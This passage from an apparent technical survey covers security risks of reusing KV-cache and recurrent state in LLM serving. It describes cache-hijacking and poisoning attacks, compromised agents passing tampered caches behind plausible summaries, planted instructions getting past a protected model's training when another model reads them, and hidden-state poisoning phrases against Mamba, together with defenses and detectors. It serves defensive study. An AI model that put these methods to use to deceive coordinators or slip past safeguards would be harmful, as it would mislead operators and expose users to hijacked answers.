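This stopped every unsafe reuse in the tests and still allowed legitimate reuse. It helped most when a new server started during a model update and loaded state that the old version had left in the shared store. The server's accuracy was 73% without the record and 92% with it. Response time changed by at most 0.34 ms, less than the normal variation between runs.

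Each configuration needs its own copy, so storage grows with the number of configurations. In one test, it grew from 214 MB to 856 MB with four configurations. When the copies no longer fit in a fixed-size cache, the time to first token rose from 24 to 65 ms.

The record doesn't cover the text before a passage, which Song and colleagues treat as a separate question, so it doesn't stop HijackKV. Adding a hash of that text to the key would stop the attack, but the server could then reuse a passage only after the same text, as in strict prefix caching. A record can still help position-independent reuse in a more limited way, by marking entries computed with no customer's text before them so that the server shares only those between customers.

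### Refusing reuse across trust domains

HijackKV works only if the attacker and victim share cache entries, so using a separate cache salt for each trust domain prevents the attack across domains. The salt must also reach the store that holds the passages, but the LMCache connector that Song and colleagues examined doesn't pass it on.

Separate salts don't protect people in the same trust domain from each other or from the documents they load. Suppose an employee's assistant reads a hostile web page and then an internal policy document. If the server saves the policy's state from that prompt and reuses it for a colleague, the web page could influence the colleague's answers even after everyone has closed the page. HijackKV didn't test this route, but the mechanism allows it. Within a domain, it is therefore safer to save state only for passages computed on their own.

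The same rule lets an operator share public documents between domains. The operator computes the documents' state in advance and doesn't let customers' requests add or replace entries. Loading every document before any customer asks for it also prevents a cache hit from revealing that someone else used it. This matters because SpliceLeak found a timing leak in this kind of cache.

### When AI agents pass each other cached state

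In some experimental systems, AI agents exchange KV caches instead of written messages. The receiving agent doesn't have to process the same text again, and a cache can carry more information than a summary. However, an agent may also receive more of another agent's input than it needs. For this reason, *LCGuard* (2026) treats shared caches as a communication channel and tries to limit how much of the input a recipient can reconstruct.

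In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied agents that each held part of the evidence and sent a coordinator a short written summary along with their full cache. On 7,405 questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 45.0% correctly with the caches and 24.4% with written messages alone. When one compromised agent replaced part of its state with random numbers, accuracy on a smaller set of 65 problems fell from 32.3% to zero, although the agent's summary still looked plausible. Filtering the summaries raised accuracy only to 15.4%.

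A check for unusually large numbers in the cache caught the random replacement every time. It missed all 65 attempts by an attacker who knew the model and kept the numbers at a normal size, and accuracy in that test was 7.7%. An HMAC tag covering the cache, the summary, and the identities of the sender, session and model worked better. It accepted all 774 legitimate caches and rejected all 295 that had changed after sending. Most of these checks used stored descriptions of the caches, and separate tests confirmed that the tag detects a change to a single number. The tag does not stop a compromised sender from signing harmful state.

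A cache can undermine the recipient's safeguards even when every agent is honest. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a main agent whose model was trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents and web pages. A smaller agent read the untrusted content and sent its cache through a translator, a program that converts one model's state into a form another can use. The table shows how often the answering model followed a planted instruction.

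| Model that read the content | Model that answered | Planted instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, 8 billion parameters | The same | 0.4% |
| Unprotected, 8 billion | The same | 34.7% |
| Unprotected, 3 billion | The same | 42.7% |
| Unprotected, 8 billion | Protected, 8 billion, no translator | 31.9% |
| Unprotected, 3 billion | Protected, 8 billion, eight translators | 1.9% to 44.2% |

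The fourth row shows that translation errors aren't the main cause. The two models there are similar enough for one to use the other's cache directly, yet most of the protection still disappeared. The protection evidently works mainly while the model reads the content, so it does little if another model has done the reading. The 1.9% figure, which comes from a single translator, doesn't indicate safety, because the main agent often refused the whole request.

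The answering model also refused harmful requests less reliably. When the reading model had lost its safety training, the answering model complied with 52% to 60% of harmful requests, compared with 19% to 30% when it read the requests itself. The researchers trained a correction for incoming caches that brought these rates close to normal. It also lowered the success rate of planted instructions from 29.6% to 10.0%, but mainly by making the model refuse more often. An attacker who knew the correction's weights could still get around it.

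Baser and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat a received cache as untrusted input. For outside content, the safest approach is to send the text and let the protected model read it. This is slower than passing the cache, which the paper reports made prefill 2.7 to 25 times faster for one published translator. But the model's training against planted instructions still applies, and filters can check and logs can record the text the model actually used.

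## Saved state in recurrent and hybrid models

The attacks described so far involve cached keys and values. Many current models also keep a recurrent state. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Jamba, Nemotron-3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among the hybrid models, which keep both kinds of state. Because a recurrent state has a fixed size, new text can weaken or overwrite what it holds about earlier text.

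### How earlier text fades

For each token, a recurrent layer updates its state by the rule

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Here xₜ is the vector for the token at position t, hₜ₋₁ is the state before that token, and hₜ is the state after it. Aₜ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, and Bₜ how much of the new token it adds. Suppose these are single numbers and A is always 0.5. Each step then halves the old content, and after ten steps

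0.5¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.098%

of it remains. With A at 0.999, 99% would remain. In Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, Aₜ depends on the current token. The model can therefore keep facts and discard filler, but whoever writes the text also influences how fast earlier text fades.

A KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so a server can check or delete one token's entry without touching the others. A recurrent state combines the contributions of all the tokens. If two tokens contribute 3 and 4 to a state of 7, the 7 doesn't show which part came from which token. An operator therefore can't cut a suspicious passage out of a saved recurrent state.

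### Text that makes a model forget

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short phrases that an attacker can use to cause such forgetting. The attacker only has to get one of these phrases into the prompt, for example through a document that an application retrieves.

Suppose each token of the phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size, and the last token adds new content of size m. After L tokens, the new content outweighs the old if

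ρᴸ × ‖h‖ < m,

where ‖h‖ is the size of the state before the phrase. If ‖h‖ is 100, m is 1 and ρ is 0.5, seven tokens are enough. In Mamba's first layer, six tokens made the state after a whole document almost identical to the state after those six tokens alone. But most inputs optimized for this effect did less harm to answers than ordinary phrases, so overwriting the first layer is not enough to make the model forget.

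To measure the effect on answers, the researchers built RoBench-25 from 120 abstracts of machine learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. The model reads one abstract, a hostile phrase and six other abstracts, then answers questions about the first. The score is

max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5),

so 0 means guessing or worse and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for the same seven phrases. For Mamba-2 and Nemotron-3-Nano, the prompt also included a reminder about the first abstract just before the question.

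| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Scores with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | 0.12 | 0.06–0.27 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.89 | 0.68–1.00 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |

The phrases had a real but modest effect on Mamba. Across all versions of the prompt, it answered 61.5% of the questions correctly without a phrase. Five of the seven phrases lowered that by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect. SmolLM3 was almost unaffected, but it has been trained to follow instructions and Mamba has not, so the difference between them may not be due to architecture. There is better evidence in the fact that Mamba's accuracy still fell by 5.4 points when the phrase stated that the text would be kept, which suggests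 that the model wasn't just following an instruction to forget.

Le Mercier and colleagues' results suggest that some of the information survives, although they call the overwriting irreversible. Adding the reminder raised Mamba's score for all seven phrases, from an average of 0.09 to 0.17. It couldn't have helped if the phrase had erased everything about the abstract. An operator can easily add such a reminder. A warning at the start of the prompt worked less well, and lowered Mamba's score from 0.24 to 0.19 when there was no attack.

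For Mamba-2, a search through 95 phrases found 37 that reduced its score to 0. This is weak evidence, because Mamba-2 answered only 56% of 240 questions correctly without any phrase. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25, and would score 0 about half the time.

Hybrids are harder to affect because their attention layers can still use the original tokens. Jamba, a hybrid, still fell to 0 on an input containing a special control marker, but so did Pythia, a pure transformer, so recurrence doesn't explain that failure. A server can prevent it by treating such markers in customers' text as ordinary characters.

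Hostile phrases may also make planted instructions more effective. Adding a combination of these phrases raised the instructions' success score from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Jamba's recurrent layers may not be the cause of its larger increase, because the models also differ in their training.

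### Detecting the phrases

Just after Mamba processed one of the phrases, the outputs of layers 28 to 37 were larger than normal. In layer 29, the average size rose from 9.5 to between 9.8 and 12.1, depending on the phrase. Le Mercier and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between this size and the benchmark score, which would make the size an excellent warning sign.

That correlation doesn't fit the scores the researchers now publish. The phrase with the largest reading had no significant effect on accuracy, and the published averages for the eight conditions give a correlation of only about −0.2. The paper describes a scoring fault that affects this phrase, where a program cuts off the first letter of each answer and then counts "rue" as wrong. The high correlation may date from before the researchers corrected it.

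*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, March 2026) presents a detector based on such traces. The detector runs a document through Mamba, takes 200 measurements for each token and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees. It can screen input to any model. The researchers trained and tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with hostile phrases added, and with harmless phrases added in the same places.

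The table shows how well CLASP detected résumés with hostile phrases. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Phrases in the test | F1 | Attacks detected | False alarms among other résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known from training | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One of 15 left out of training | 96.9% | 96.3% | about 1% |
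| A whole family left out, best case | 98.3% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| A whole family left out, worst case | 82.2% | 82.6% | 9.2% |

If one résumé in 1,000 contains a known phrase, CLASP would raise about four false alarms for each real one. At the worst-case rate, it would raise about 92 false alarms and could still miss the attack. The results for unfamiliar phrases are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test data to choose the best alarm threshold for each test.

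CLASP needs less than 4 GB of GPU memory and processes 1,032 tokens per second with 32 processor cores, or 129 with one. An average résumé of 1,268 tokens takes about 1.2 seconds with 32 cores, or 10 seconds with one. A 100,000-token prompt would take 97 seconds even with 32 cores, so CLASP is better suited to screening short documents than to live requests with long prompts.

It is also unclear how much CLASP relies on damage to the state and how much on the wording. One of the phrases it learned to treat as harmless lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points in the poisoning study. Nobody has tested CLASP on documents other than résumés or against an attacker who knows how it works. Its mistakes often involved semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I". The researchers recommend that a person review every flagged résumé.

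### How servers save snapshots

A recurrent state can't be truncated to an earlier position, so a server can resume from that position only if it saved a copy of the state, or snapshot, there. *Marconi* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first efficient prefix cache for hybrid models based on such snapshots.

By default, vLLM saves snapshots at fixed intervals, which Wang and Wang give as 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B. If a chatbot's instructions are 1,024 tokens long, the Qwen server can resume at token 528 and recompute the other 496, but the Falcon server has to start from the beginning. *HiState* (2026) explains that this recomputation is necessary even if the KV cache for the whole text is still available.

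A snapshot for Qwen3.5-9B takes 49.1 MiB, however long the text is, so a server can keep only a few hundred. FrontierReplay saves snapshots at the points where later requests are most likely to continue, such as the end of a conversation turn. In Wang and Wang's tests, 79% to 100% of reusable tokens ended at one of these points.

When a request hits the cache, SGLang copies the snapshot into memory reserved for that request, according to PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025). The request can then update its copy without changing the saved one. SGLang and vLLM can also send snapshots from prefill machines to decode machines. Lucchesi and Hu (2026), in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, point out that a snapshot contains no separate tokens, so one computed from a single placeholder token is the same size as one computed from a 700,000-token prompt. Checking the size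 would not reveal that prefill had processed the wrong text, so comparing token counts is still necessary.

Hybrid models have also had their own memory faults. In vLLM, attention and recurrent layers share a pool of memory but can use different number formats. vadiklyutiy (2026), a vLLM contributor, found that an attention layer reusing memory could read leftover recurrent state as invalid numbers. These spread to other requests that used the same block, and accuracy fell over time. The proposed fix clears newly assigned attention blocks. Tianshu Yu (2026) warned in another proposed change that requests could corrupt each other's recurrent state through a shared placeholder block, but vLLM's developers closed it without adopting it.

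### Which KV cache risks carry over

A hybrid model still has a KV cache in its attention layers, so all the earlier risks apply there. The next table covers the recurrent part. Its entries are inferences from how the systems work, because researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks only on KV caches.

| Risk shown for KV caches | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing cache hits | Yes, but less precisely with widely spaced snapshots | A hit still skips prefill, but the attacker has to match all the text up to the next snapshot |
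| Returning the wrong entry | Yes | The server still finds snapshots by a key computed from the text |
| Leftover memory and late writes | Yes | Servers reuse the memory and send snapshots over the network |
| Recovering text from a copied state | Partly | The state retains information, but the published recovery methods use separate keys and values for each token |
| Altered numbers in a saved state | Yes, with unknown effects on answers | Every request that copies the snapshot starts from the altered numbers |
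| Reusing a passage after different text | Not with exact snapshots | A snapshot covers everything from the first token and can't supply one passage alone |

With vLLM's default snapshot interval for Qwen3.5-9B, an attacker timing cache hits has to match 528 more tokens to reach the next snapshot. Reaching it saves about 28 ms of prefill, by Wang and Wang's measurements on an Nvidia A800. Like vLLM's smaller blocks, this interval makes it harder to recover unknown text, but not to test whether a long document the attacker already has is in the cache. Separate cache salts prevent both attacks.

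A copied snapshot also needs protection, even though nobody can read it token by token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examined private information that remains in the state of two model families after the original input. It also measured physical signals while the models ran and traced them to the recurrent state rather than the attention cache.

HijackKV depends on reusing passages out of context. LMCache's *Hybrid Attention Models* says that CacheBlend, the method LMCache uses for this, does not work with these recurrent models. Some experimental caches instead rebuild an approximate state from the last few hundred tokens. Wang and Wang tested one of these, SuffixReplay, without an attacker and found that it lost 13% to 17% of accuracy on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens.

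A poisoned prompt can also leave a damaged snapshot. With exact prefix matching, only requests that contain the same hostile phrase can reuse it. A checksum would not detect the damage, and recomputing the state from the same prompt would reproduce it. Unlike with HijackKV, the phrase appears in the logged prompt, where a reviewer or a detector can find it.

LMCache stores a hybrid model's recurrent state separately from its attention state. A single integrity tag should cover both parts, because an intruder could otherwise combine valid parts from different prompts. Comparing a cached answer word for word with a fresh one is not a reliable check because, according to LMCache, the two can differ even when nothing is wrong.

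### State files that users exchange

Users of RWKV, a family of purely recurrent models, also save states as files and share them. RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* explains how to train a model's initial state while keeping its weights fixed. The result is a small file that changes the model's behavior much as a long prompt would, and other people can load it with the same base model.

*RWKV-6-State-for-st*, shoumenchougou's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 32 MB state files for a 14-billion-parameter model, including one for humorous Chinese verse and one for classical literature. Another collection, *RWKV States*, includes states trained for answering questions from retrieved documents.

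Loading such a file is state injection by design, because the model starts from a state that doesn't come from the user's prompt. The user can't read the file as text to see what it makes the model do. Hugging Face marks shoumenchougou's files as "Safe", but a scan for malicious code can't show how a state will affect answers. Loading the tutorial's `.pth` files can also be unsafe, as described earlier.

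No one appears to have published a test of a malicious or tampered saved recurrent state. The closest work is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which added a calculated vector to the state of Mamba and RWKV-v5 and changed how the models responded. The researchers were studying how the models work, and did not test whether someone could hide harmful behavior in a shared file. Ganesh and colleagues replaced part of a transformer's KV cache with state from another topic, but no one appears to have published an equivalent experiment on a recurrent model.

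Without such tests, nobody can say how much harm a malicious state file could do or whether a scanner would detect it. Users should therefore treat these files as carefully as model weights, by getting them from a trusted source, recording a hash of the approved version, and retesting the model with the state loaded.
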